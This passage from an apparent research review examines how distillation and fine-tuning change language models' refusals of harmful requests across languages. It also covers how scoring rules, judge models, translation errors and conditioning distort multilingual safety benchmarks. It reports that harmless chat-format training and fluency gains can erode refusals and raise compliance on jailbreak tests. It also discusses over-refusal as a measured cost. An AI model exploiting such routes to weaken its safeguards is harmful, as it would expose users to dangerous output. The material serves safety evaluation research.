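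The LoRA experiment used a learning rate at least ten times as high as the other study's, but this may not explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues also tried rates down to 0.00001, within the other study's range, and found no overall improvement in safety. They tested full training with Gemma, which the other study did not use, so the difference between LoRA and full training could still matter for Llama or Qwen.

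The training answers are the most likely cause. GPT-4o was explicitly told to refuse, but o1-mini was not. When the students learned only from o1-mini's plain refusals, both of the shared models became safer. To test this, researchers could train the same model on each set of answers with identical settings, and report unsafe and invalid answers separately.

The two studies agree more closely about languages absent from the training data. With Qin and colleagues' supervised baseline, Llama 2's average failure rate rose from 22.03% to 26.03%. The rise came from two untrained languages, Thai (51.43% to 95.87%) and Swahili (32.06% to 94.92%). Across the other eight languages, the average fell from 17.1% to 8.7%. Qwen3 improved on average but got worse in Javanese, from 19.68% to 35.87%. These figures count invalid answers as failures, so some of the increase may be due to incoherent answers.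 On-policy MSD used the same training questions and lowered the failure rate in all of these cases.

### When a model learns to write better but not to refuse

A model that writes nonsense in Swahili can't give much useful help with a harmful request. If training improves its Swahili, it may become more dangerous even though its judgement hasn't changed. The unsafe rate depends on both:

unsafe rate = (1 − i) · h,

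where i is the share of answers that are invalid and h is the share of the remaining, intelligible answers that are unsafe. Suppose that half of a model's intelligible answers are unsafe. If invalid answers fall from 80% to 60%, the unsafe rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The safe rate doubles too, so a report that counted only refusals would record the same change as progress.

Something like this happened to Qwen3 in Swahili and Javanese, which the o1-mini training did not cover. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers and 7.6% of its Javanese answers were invalid. Zhang and colleagues report that after training, invalid answers fell by about 10% and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Since the new intelligible answers were mostly unsafe rather than refusals, h must have risen as well.

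Qin and colleagues report only a combined failure rate of 94.92% for the untrained Qwen3's Swahili answers, but we can use the 87% to estimate how many were unsafe. If 87 of those percentage points were invalid answers, about eight were unsafe, compared with 6.67 after MSD. On this estimate, MSD hardly changed the number of harmful answers, but it made the model intelligible much more often, so h fell from roughly 60% to about 16%. The estimate is rough because it combines measurements from two groups whose settings for generating answers may have differed. It suggests that MSD taught the model to refuse in much of the Swahili it newly managed to write, whereas the o1-mini replies did not.

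Better fluency made Llama 3 safer in the reported run, where its unsafe rates in Swahili and Javanese fell by about three percentage points. Invalid Javanese answers halved, and safe ones rose by 77%. As with MSD, one possible reason is that Llama already linked harmful Swahili requests to refusal more strongly than Qwen did.

Fluency also explains little of the harm in the larger models, for which the paper gives both rates. The last column in the table can be calculated from the other two.

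| | Unsafe, before and after | Invalid, before and after | Unsafe share of intelligible answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 3.17%, 11.6% | 17.9%, 22.5% | 3.9%, 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.76%, 11.6% | 2.95%, 0.44% | 4.9%, 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.86%, 7.71% | 9.68%, 8.16% | 7.6%, 8.4% |

Llama 2 became both less coherent and more harmful. Gemma 3's unsafe rate rose by almost seven points. It had so few invalid answers to begin with that eliminating all of them could have accounted for at most three of those points.

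### Training that contains no safety data

Developers mostly use distillation to make a model more capable, with training data that has nothing to do with safety. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether this also weakens refusals. They took three small models that already had safety training and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers.

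The loss gave equal weight to two goals, matching the dataset's answers and matching the teacher's word probabilities:

L = 0.5 · L(answers) + 0.5 · D(teacher ‖ student).

They trained each student in two formats, a chat template and a plain format. The chat template wraps the text in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, as deployed chatbots do. The plain format omits these markers. All the students took the tests in the chat format. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two English collections of harmful requests.

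| Harmful requests complied with | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

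Training on harmless material in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that during safety training, a model learns to associate the turn markers with checking whether to refuse, and that training on thousands of harmless conversations weakens this association.

The students' activations partly fit this idea. After training in the chat format, the cosine similarity between the students' refusal direction and the original was only 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. After plain training, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above in all three. But Llama's compliance on HarmBench more than doubled even with plain training, so a model can keep its refusal direction almost unchanged and still comply with more harmful requests. The researchers also calculated the direction using harmless prompts from Dolly, which the students had just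 trained on, so some of the shift may reflect familiarity with those prompts rather than a change in how the models represent harm.

Training in the plain format doesn't reliably fix the problem. The plain-trained students did better partly because they were tested in a different format from the one they were trained in. When tested in the plain format, Gemma complied with 40.99% of SORRY-Bench requests after plain training, compared with 19.92% for the original model. Plain training also provided less of the usefulness that distillation was meant to add. For Llama, training on an equal mixture of the two formats gave nearly all of the improvement in ordinary instruction-following. Its HarmBench rate was 23.06%, which was lower than with either format alone but still almost twice the original rate.

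All of these experiments were in English. SDRRL and COPSD also train on harmless material, but their original papers include no tests with harmful requests, so the results can't show whether either method weakens refusals. Developers who use them to improve a chatbot should retest its refusals afterwards, in both English and the target language. On-policy training may do less harm to refusals, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did less damage to a model's other abilities, but they did not measure safety.

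### Do word probabilities do more damage than answers?

Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous conference submission in which several kinds of distillation weakened safety. Training on the teacher's word probabilities did about 50% more damage than training on its answers alone, even though probabilities carry more information and might be expected to transfer the teacher's safeguards better.

Budathoki and colleagues also trained the same students on Dolly's answers without a teacher, and their results don't show a consistent difference in safety. In the chat format, adding the teacher made Llama much less safe on HarmBench (39.75%, against 22.50% without it). It made Gemma less safe on one of the two usable tests and slightly safer on the other, and Qwen slightly safer on both. The published scores for the remaining two tests can't be compared because they appear to mix percentages with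 fractions.

An experiment by Qin and colleagues shows that training on a teacher's probabilities can improve safety, even when the teacher is an outside model. Qwen3-8B wrote its own replies to the XSafety questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored them token by token. The failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.68% to 12.07%, close to the 10.04% for MSD. The XSafety questions called for refusals, which the teacher could supply, whereas in the Dolly experiments the teacher demonstrated only helpfulness.

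**The behaviour shown in training therefore seems to matter more than whether the student learns from answers or from probabilities.** MSD also uses probabilities, and its results give no reason to avoid them. When its teacher was given a ready-made refusal, training mainly damaged general ability.

### Refusing too much

A model can lower its unsafe rate by refusing everything. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. It makes a chatbot less useful, possibly most of all for people who use a language the model understands poorly.

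A simple model shows why. Suppose that a language model gives each request a score for how harmful it seems and refuses above some threshold. Harmful and harmless requests both have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart. To refuse 95% of harmful requests, the threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful average. The share of harmless requests it then refuses is

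1 − Φ(d − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Distance between harmful and harmless requests, d | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 74% |

Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba at almost the same rate, which corresponds to a d of about 0.1 in this simple model. Lowering the threshold until Qwen2.5 refused 95% of harmful requests would make it refuse about 94% of harmless ones. Good safety training has to increase d in the target language by teaching the language model to tell the two kinds of request apart. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't show whether training has done this or just lowered the threshold.

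Most of the evidence in this field comes from such tests. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether their plain-refusal models turned away harmless requests, and arithmetic scores don't measure this. The repair also removed the examples in which the teacher engaged carefully with a sensitive subject, which are the most likely to teach a model when it can help. Deng and colleagues wanted more such answers because they suspected that bare refusals were making their model less useful. Fuller answers may therefore keep a model useful but make it somewhat less safe, at least when another model writes them.

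MSD doesn't need answers in its training set, so developers could add harmless questions for little more than the cost of translating them. If the teacher answers them helpfully, the student learns when not to refuse. A useful test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, in the training languages and in some others.

### Faults in the teacher

Self-distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes, some of which are hard to foresee. For example, if recognizing a request as harmful takes local knowledge, the request may look harmless in English translation, and the teacher will then confidently give the wrong training signal.

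Qin and colleagues' average results show no sign that MSD amplified the teacher's harmful answers. Where a student still failed more often than its teacher, it had not fully learned the teacher's safer behavior. But averages could hide amplification on particular kinds of request, and the paper doesn't report results by request type.

Off-policy training makes faults easier to catch, because a developer can discard the teacher's bad replies before training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their plain-refusal filter. With on-policy training, the developer would first have to find the questions the teacher handles badly, for example by having it answer each one once, and then leave them out.

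### Conditions for harm

The experiments suggest that distillation makes a model less safe only under specific conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Using an outside teacher is not enough by itself, since distilling from Qwen3-32B made a smaller model safer.

| Condition | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training answers discuss dangerous subjects instead of declining | With plain refusals only, Llama 3 and Qwen3 became safer than before training | The filter removed other bad answers too |
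| The training contains only harmless chat | All three students of Budathoki and colleagues complied with more harmful requests | English only |
| The model learns to write a weak language without learning to refuse in it | Qwen3 gave fewer invalid and more unsafe answers in Swahili and Javanese | Llama 3 became safer in the same languages |
| The training leaves out languages that people will use | Supervised training raised Llama 2's failures in Thai and Swahili | The failures include invalid answers |
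| The teacher changes quickly along with the student | MSD with 5% updates failed more often on MultiJail than the untrained Qwen3 | One model |

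## Why are safety scores in different languages hard to compare?

Two papers report very different failure rates on the MultiJail test for Qwen3-8B before any additional training. Qin and colleagues, who developed MSD, found that the model failed on 21.68% of prompts, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who trained models on o1-mini's refusals, reported 5.7%. Both groups tested all ten languages and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. More than half of the difference comes from how they counted invalid answers.

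### One model, two failure rates

Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as failures, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't. This matters most in Swahili, which Qwen3 writes very badly. Its Swahili failure rate of 94.92% accounts for about 9.5 of the 21.68 points in Qin and colleagues' average. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests, 87% of Qwen3's Swahili answers and 7.6% of its Javanese ones were invalid. Counting only those answers as failures would raise their 5.7% figure to about 15.2%.

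That leaves about 6.5 points unexplained. The counting rule can't explain much of the difference in stronger languages, because Qin and colleagues describe invalid answers as negligible outside Swahili. Yet in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, Qin and colleagues report an average failure rate of 10.3%, compared with an unsafe rate of 2.7% in the other paper.

Several other choices could explain the gap. Each group wrote its own grading instructions, so GPT-4o may have judged the same kind of answer safe under one set and unsafe under the other. Qwen3's answers also depend on whether it reasons before replying and on the sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks each word. A fixed token limit cuts off more answers in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens. Grading the same answers with both groups' instructions would show how much of the remaining gap comes from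 the grading.

### Counting answers that make no sense

Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Swahili. The numbers below are invented, but the Swahili column is close to the estimate for Qwen3 in the previous section.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 91 | 5 |
| Unsafe answers | 8 | 8 |
| Invalid answers | 1 | 87 |
| Unsafe, as a share of all answers | 8% | 8% |
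| Unsafe or invalid, as a share of all answers | 9% | 95% |
| Unsafe, as a share of intelligible answers | 8% | 62% |

The two languages are equally safe under the first rule, which measures how much harmful material the model produces. Swahili is more than ten times worse under the second, which measures how often the model fails to respond properly. The third rule comes closest to measuring the model's judgement, but its Swahili score is based on only 13 answers.

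*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule, treating invalid answers as missing at random. This does little harm in the study's data because only 0.7% of answers were invalid or missing, but it would be a bad assumption for Qwen3's Swahili answers.

Many graders use only two labels, safe and unsafe, and a garbled answer then usually counts as safe. In an example from Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, which used code-mixed prompts (ones that switch between languages within a sentence), a two-label score rated 96% of the answers safe, but only 66% were genuine refusals. *RedVox* (2026), a study of eight models that process speech, uses a separate label for answers that are "safe by accident". The safest model overall, GPT-realtime2, gave such answers 9.9% of the time because it had misunderstood the request. If it understood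 speech better, some of those answers might become harmful.

Over-refusal can also differ between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two models in English and 11 other languages, using harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the harmful requests in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused harmful requests at about the same rate in every language, so a test of harmful requests alone would show almost no gap. But Qwen wrongly refused 6.4% of the harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

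### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A failure rate doesn't show whether the model was weak, the prompts were hard or the language caused trouble. Educational testing has a standard tool for a similar problem. Item response theory estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of who got what right. Zhang, Patel and colleagues applied it to safety, with models as the students and safe answers as the correct ones. In their formula, the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

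P(safe) = σ( α_i · [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

- **θ_j** is the model's general robustness, and **δ_jL** is how much more or less robust it is in this language.
- **β_i** is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- **γ_L** is the general difficulty of the language, for all prompts and models.
- **τ_iL** is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
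- **α_i** is how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. For English, δ, γ and τ are set to zero. The table gives three invented cases, each with α = 1 and δ = 0.

| | θ | β | γ | τ | θ − β − γ − τ | Probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Target language, ordinary prompt | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
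| Target language, prompt with its own gap | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 31% |

Averaging the last two rows would make the model look unsafe across the whole language, even though most of the unsafe responses come from one prompt. That prompt might be mistranslated, or the model might classify its subject as harmful only in English.

The data alone can't separate all these terms, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a prior that pushes the other τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support a gap.

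The researchers' simulations show that the anchors are a weak point. When 40% of the prompts had a gap, with sizes drawn from the estimates on real data, 17% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 40% for anchors chosen at random. In the hardest simulation, where half the prompts had a gap and every gap made the target language less safe, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than chance. The gaps estimated from the real data were much less one-sided, with about 59% positive and 41% negative, but those estimates also depend on the anchors.

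The study covers 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. The researchers ran most of them with four sampling settings, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers, about 1.9 million in total. Repeating the prompts matters more in weak languages, where the models were more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

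Knowing only the language of a request barely helped predict whether the answer would be safe. Predictions from the language alone had an AUC of 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of safe and unsafe answers. The full formula scored 0.94. Without τ, which represents gaps specific to a prompt and language, it scored 0.89, so including these gaps improves the predictions. Gaps larger than the language's general effect were most common in the weakest languages. They occurred in 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

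The formula has limits as a way to rank models. θ mostly reflects how a model behaves in English, because English is the reference language, although the paper describes θ as independent of language. Other reference languages gave similar but not identical rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. When the researchers fitted the formula without a whole family of models, it predicted that family's answers less well than a simple average for each prompt and language did (0.83 against 0.86).

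### Models that are less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Several configurations share a model, so there are fewer than 22 independent cases. With one configuration per model, English had the highest rate in six of 16.

The effect is large in Grok. Its unsafe rate, averaged over its configurations, was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The effect is much less striking in DeepSeek, where the unsafe rate was only about 3% overall, or roughly nine of the 315 prompts in each language. With so few unsafe responses, a few prompts could change which language came out worst.

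Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. To check, the researchers had a smaller model look for answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language. Excluding these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. But the researchers had told the smaller model to count every refusal as a sign of understanding, so the check would have missed any requests that Grok refused after recognising just one alarming word. Testing Grok on harmless requests with similar words would help show whether this happened.

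The finding also held on XSafety, where English was again the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations joined it. Whether English is a model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the test. Earlier work also found English to be less safe on particular subjects. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55% of the English prompts in a category on crime and propaganda, compared with 96.5% of the German ones.

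**Developers therefore can't assume that English is the safest language to use as the teacher.** Using self-distillation to make Grok's Bengali refusals resemble its English ones might make Grok less safe. The study didn't include any of the four models that Qin and colleagues trained, and Qin and colleagues' results with Chinese as the source suggest that a good teacher needs more than a low failure rate. Developers can check more directly by measuring the teacher's answers with its full prompt before training begins.

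### Choosing which requests to compare

Some researchers take only the requests that a model handled safely in English and measure how often it fails on them in other languages. This restriction, called conditioning, seems to isolate the effect of language, but it can also change which model looks safer.

A study published in October 2026 tested ten models in 79 languages. Among requests handled safely in English, unsafe rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The researchers conditioned the results in three ways, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which one was used. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* describes research of the same size (210,000 model-prompt pairs) by a company that supplies multilingual training data, and it may be the same project.

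An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. Models A and B each receive 100 harmful requests in both English and Swahili. The table groups the requests by how each model handled them in English and counts the unsafe Swahili answers in each group.

| Result in English | Requests | A: unsafe in Swahili | B: unsafe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models safe | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Only A safe | 30 | 17 | 24 |
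| Neither safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **All requests** | **100** | **30 (30%)** | **40 (40%)** |

A is at least as safe as B in every row. But A was safe in English on 90 requests and failed on 20 of these in Swahili (22%), while B was safe in English on only 60 and failed on six (10%). B looks about twice as safe because its failures in English removed the harder requests from its own test. If we use only the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, A is safer again, failing on 5% in Swahili compared with 10% for B.

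Measuring the drop from English has a similar flaw. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) groups models by how far their safety falls in other languages. In the example, A's failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, while B shows no drop in safety because it fails on 40% of requests in both languages.

Chance also makes safety scores hard to compare. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any request unsafely, whatever the language. Of the requests it happens to answer safely in English, it will fail on about 20% in Swahili, but it would also fail on about 20% if researchers asked again in English. A failure rate measured only on requests the model first answered safely in English is therefore hard to interpret without a second English run.

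Test designers can condition a test on English results without describing it that way. For *TukaBench* (2026), people wrote new prompts in English, and the designers removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. They then translated and localised the rest into seven African languages. This makes the test harder, but it favours prompts that the model is less likely to refuse in English, so it may understate the gap between English and the other languages.

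### Who grades the answers?

Researchers usually use a judge model to grade answers because people can't read millions of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages and may not properly understand the answers they grade. It also criticises the widespread reliance on a single judge. Subtle harm is especially hard for judges to detect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in 28 languages in which judge models struggled to recognise bias and microaggressions.

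A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap where none exists. If s is the share of unsafe answers it catches and f is the share of other answers it wrongly calls unsafe, then

measured unsafe rate = s · (true rate) + f · (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time in both English and Javanese. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 5.7%. If it catches 80% and wrongly flags 6% in Javanese, the measured rate is 9.7%. The model looks less safe in Javanese because of the judge's false alarms, even though the judge also misses more of the harmful answers there.

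Simple percentages of agreement can hide such errors because unsafe answers are rare. Two graders who each call 95% of answers safe at random will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Zhang, Patel and colleagues report it by language, both among three judge models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and between GPT-5.2 and human graders.

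| Agreement (κ) | English | Korean | Thai | Swahili | Bengali | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among three judge models | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 and human graders | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The judges agreed least in Javanese and Bengali, though not drastically less than in English. The human figures are less reliable because they come from only 30 answers per language. Native speakers helped grade only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For the other foreign languages, the graders used Google Translate. The perfect score in Swahili therefore shows that GPT-5.2 agreed with people reading a machine translation.

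Changing the judge can also change the scores substantially. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-5.2, the unsafe rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose from 6.60% to 9.74%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose to 7.77%, while the rates for the Grok and DeepSeek models fell slightly. This is consistent with GPT-5.2 being lenient towards a model from its own family, but three models are too few to establish that.

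Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared judges in the o1-mini study, using 3,150 answers from Llama 3. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by 1.93 points on the share of unsafe answers and by 3.36 points on the share of invalid ones. Both differences are larger than the 1.4-point rise in the unsafe rate after training in their main Llama run, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same judge throughout.

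Some researchers translate the answers into English before grading them. Wang and colleagues did this for PolyRefuse, and *S-Eval* (2024) uses the same approach. The judge can then work in its strongest language, but it grades the translator's text rather than the model's. The translator may make a garbled answer look usable, or lose the detail that made an answer harmful. Translation also hides whether the model replied in the user's language.

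Another option is to give the judge the answer in its original language and the request in English, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* does. This helps if the judge understands the answer but not the translated request, though it fails if translation changed the request's meaning.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a more careful joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. A judge model graded the answers, and then people graded them too. The paper reports how often the people and the judge model disagreed as a separate result, alongside the rates of refusal and acceptable answers.

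### When the prompt changes in translation

MultiJail's translations contain errors, even though native speakers wrote them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. These speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11% of the prompts.

Some translation errors removed the harm from the prompt. In one Bengali prompt, a slang term for starting a car without its key became "warm a car". In another, a word for illegal drugs became "medicine". A helpful answer to the altered prompt may be harmless. Yet GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the answers to the car prompt as unsafe, so either the models responded to the original meaning or GPT-5.2 graded the answers as if they had.

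Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts, but a few bad prompts can still distort detailed results. The researchers conclude that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, which had an average τ of 4.02 among the 100 largest gaps. The car prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Without those seven, the average for theft would fall to about 2.1, below most other categories.

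A correct translation can also lose the force of the original prompt. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps between languages and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, some prompts referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the target language.

The English originals have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A test that counts refusals as safe rewards a model for declining such questions. Faults like these matter more when researchers compare languages than when they compare the same model before and after training in one language, because the before-and-after tests use the same bad prompts.

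A safety test can also measure ability by mistake. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts in English and five other languages. One group of prompts turned out to measure what the model could do rather than what it was willing to do. On the remaining 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of the other languages. That is good evidence of a gap, but zero out of 75 is still compatible with a true rate of about 4% unsafe answers in English.

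### Tests written for local users

Translated tests mostly cover dangers that English speakers thought of. Culturally localised versions can include dangers and phrasing that a translation would miss, but they don't always produce higher failure rates. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts got past the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Localising the prompts raised the attack success rate further for Apertus-8B in all eight languages shown, but lowered it in most of those languages for three other models. In the LoDNA study, Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations sometimes preserved the harmful intent more reliably than localised versions did.

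The largest recent collection of local prompts comes from a competition run by the mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, a data-science platform. Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers published 4,216 validated tests on 29 July 2026 as the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark.

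Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, Hausa for 21.6% and Yoruba for 14.1%. Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have smaller shares. The subjects include illegal activity, misinformation and unsafe medical advice.

The published material doesn't include model scores, so it can't yet show which models fail or whether self-distillation would help them. A simple average of future scores would mostly reflect Swahili, which has about ten times as many tests as Akan. And because people wrote the tests separately for each language rather than translating a common set, a higher failure rate in Hausa than in Zulu could just mean that the Hausa attacks were better. A benchmark like this is best for comparing models within a language, because comparing languages requires matched prompts, which bring translation problems.

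### What developers publish

Developers usually describe a new model's safety tests in a report called a system card. Yong and colleagues found few system cards that covered safety work in several languages, but their 2025 count doesn't include those of 2026 models.

Developers seem to see the problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in low-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief also covers dialects and transliteration (writing a language in another script).

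A single figure for "non-English" prompts in a system card would hide most of this variation, and it can depend heavily on which languages are included. In Qin and colleagues' results, leaving out Swahili would lower the untrained Qwen3's average failure rate from 21.7% to 13.5%.

### The minimum for a fair comparison

A report that compares safety across languages should publish at least the following:

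- **Separate counts for each model and language.** Readers need the numbers of safe, unsafe and invalid answers, and of replies in the wrong language, to apply their own counting rule.
- **Results on harmless requests.** These should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, in every language tested.
- **Results for all prompts.** If the report also gives a conditional rate, it should state how many requests remain for each model and include a second English run.
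- **The history of the prompts.** This includes who wrote and translated them, whether a model's answers helped select them, what fluent speakers found when they checked them, and how the scores change without the faulty ones.
- **The judge's error rates in each language.** Fluent speakers should grade a sample of the original answers, with enough unsafe ones to show how many the judge misses. The report should also include the judge's instructions.
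- **The settings used to generate answers.** The most important are the system prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit and whether the model reasons before it replies.
- **The uncertainty of each rate.** With 315 prompts and one answer to each, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

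## Why do translated tests of capability mislead?

Most multilingual tests of capability were first written in English. The translation, the subject matter and the program that marks the answers can all change a score even when the model stays the same. This can happen even with arithmetic problems, which may seem more reliable than tests of refusals because each has one right answer and needs no judge model.

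Translations of MMLU, the English multiple-choice exam, vary widely in how they were made. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 translated the most widely used multilingual version, which covers 26 languages. OpenAI hired professional translators for its MMMLU, which covers 14. Singh and colleagues made their own version with Google Translate and had people correct part of it. Of the exam's roughly 14,000 questions, paid annotators edited an average of 789 per language in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers edited an average of 362 per language in 11 others.

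### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Professional translators worked on MGSM's 250 school arithmetic problems, but the translations still contain errors that change the answer. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025) found a German problem where the question of how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts had become how many are. In another problem, "5 less" became "5 times less".

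They found a second fault in a widely used marking program. If a model writing in French gave two thousand as "2.000", the program read it as 2. Fixing the program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and then correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%. Gemma 3 27B often answered Bengali problems in Bengali digits, which the program didn't convert. Gemma's score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with the marking fixed, and to 91.2% with the questions corrected too.

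The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its own English result, before and after both corrections.

| Gap to English, before and after | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6, 1.2 | 3.2, 0.4 | 2.4, 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6, 2.0 | 53.2, 8.8 | 12.0, 8.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2, 2.0 | 15.2, 4.8 | 22.0, 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2, 4.0 | 20.4, 11.6 | 13.2, 12.0 |

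Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages mostly disappears, which is true for the strongest models. But for the two smallest models in the table, most of the gap in Swahili remained. Researchers have used cross-lingual self-distillation on even smaller models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the weakness of those models in low-resource languages is probably real too.

The corrected scores may also be somewhat too high. The researchers looked for problems that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the translation or reworded the problems until models could solve them. This repairs bad translations, but it can also make a hard problem easier. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic model, likewise checked only questions that at least one strong model had missed. It removed 3,634 of the 69,168 questions (5.3%) in 15 Arabic test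 sets, and as much as 18.2% of one set.

COPSD's main test, AfriMGSM, needs a similar audit. The corrected MGSM includes Swahili but none of the other 16 languages in which Liu and colleagues tested COPSD. Peter and colleagues had to reword 22 of the 250 English problems, for example because it was unclear whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds. A faithful translation into Ewe or Zulu would keep that ambiguity. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports that marking AfriMGSM answers by checking whether they contained the right number worked badly, because models phrase their answers differently across languages. Its researchers used a judge model instead.

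### How much do machine-translated tests get wrong?

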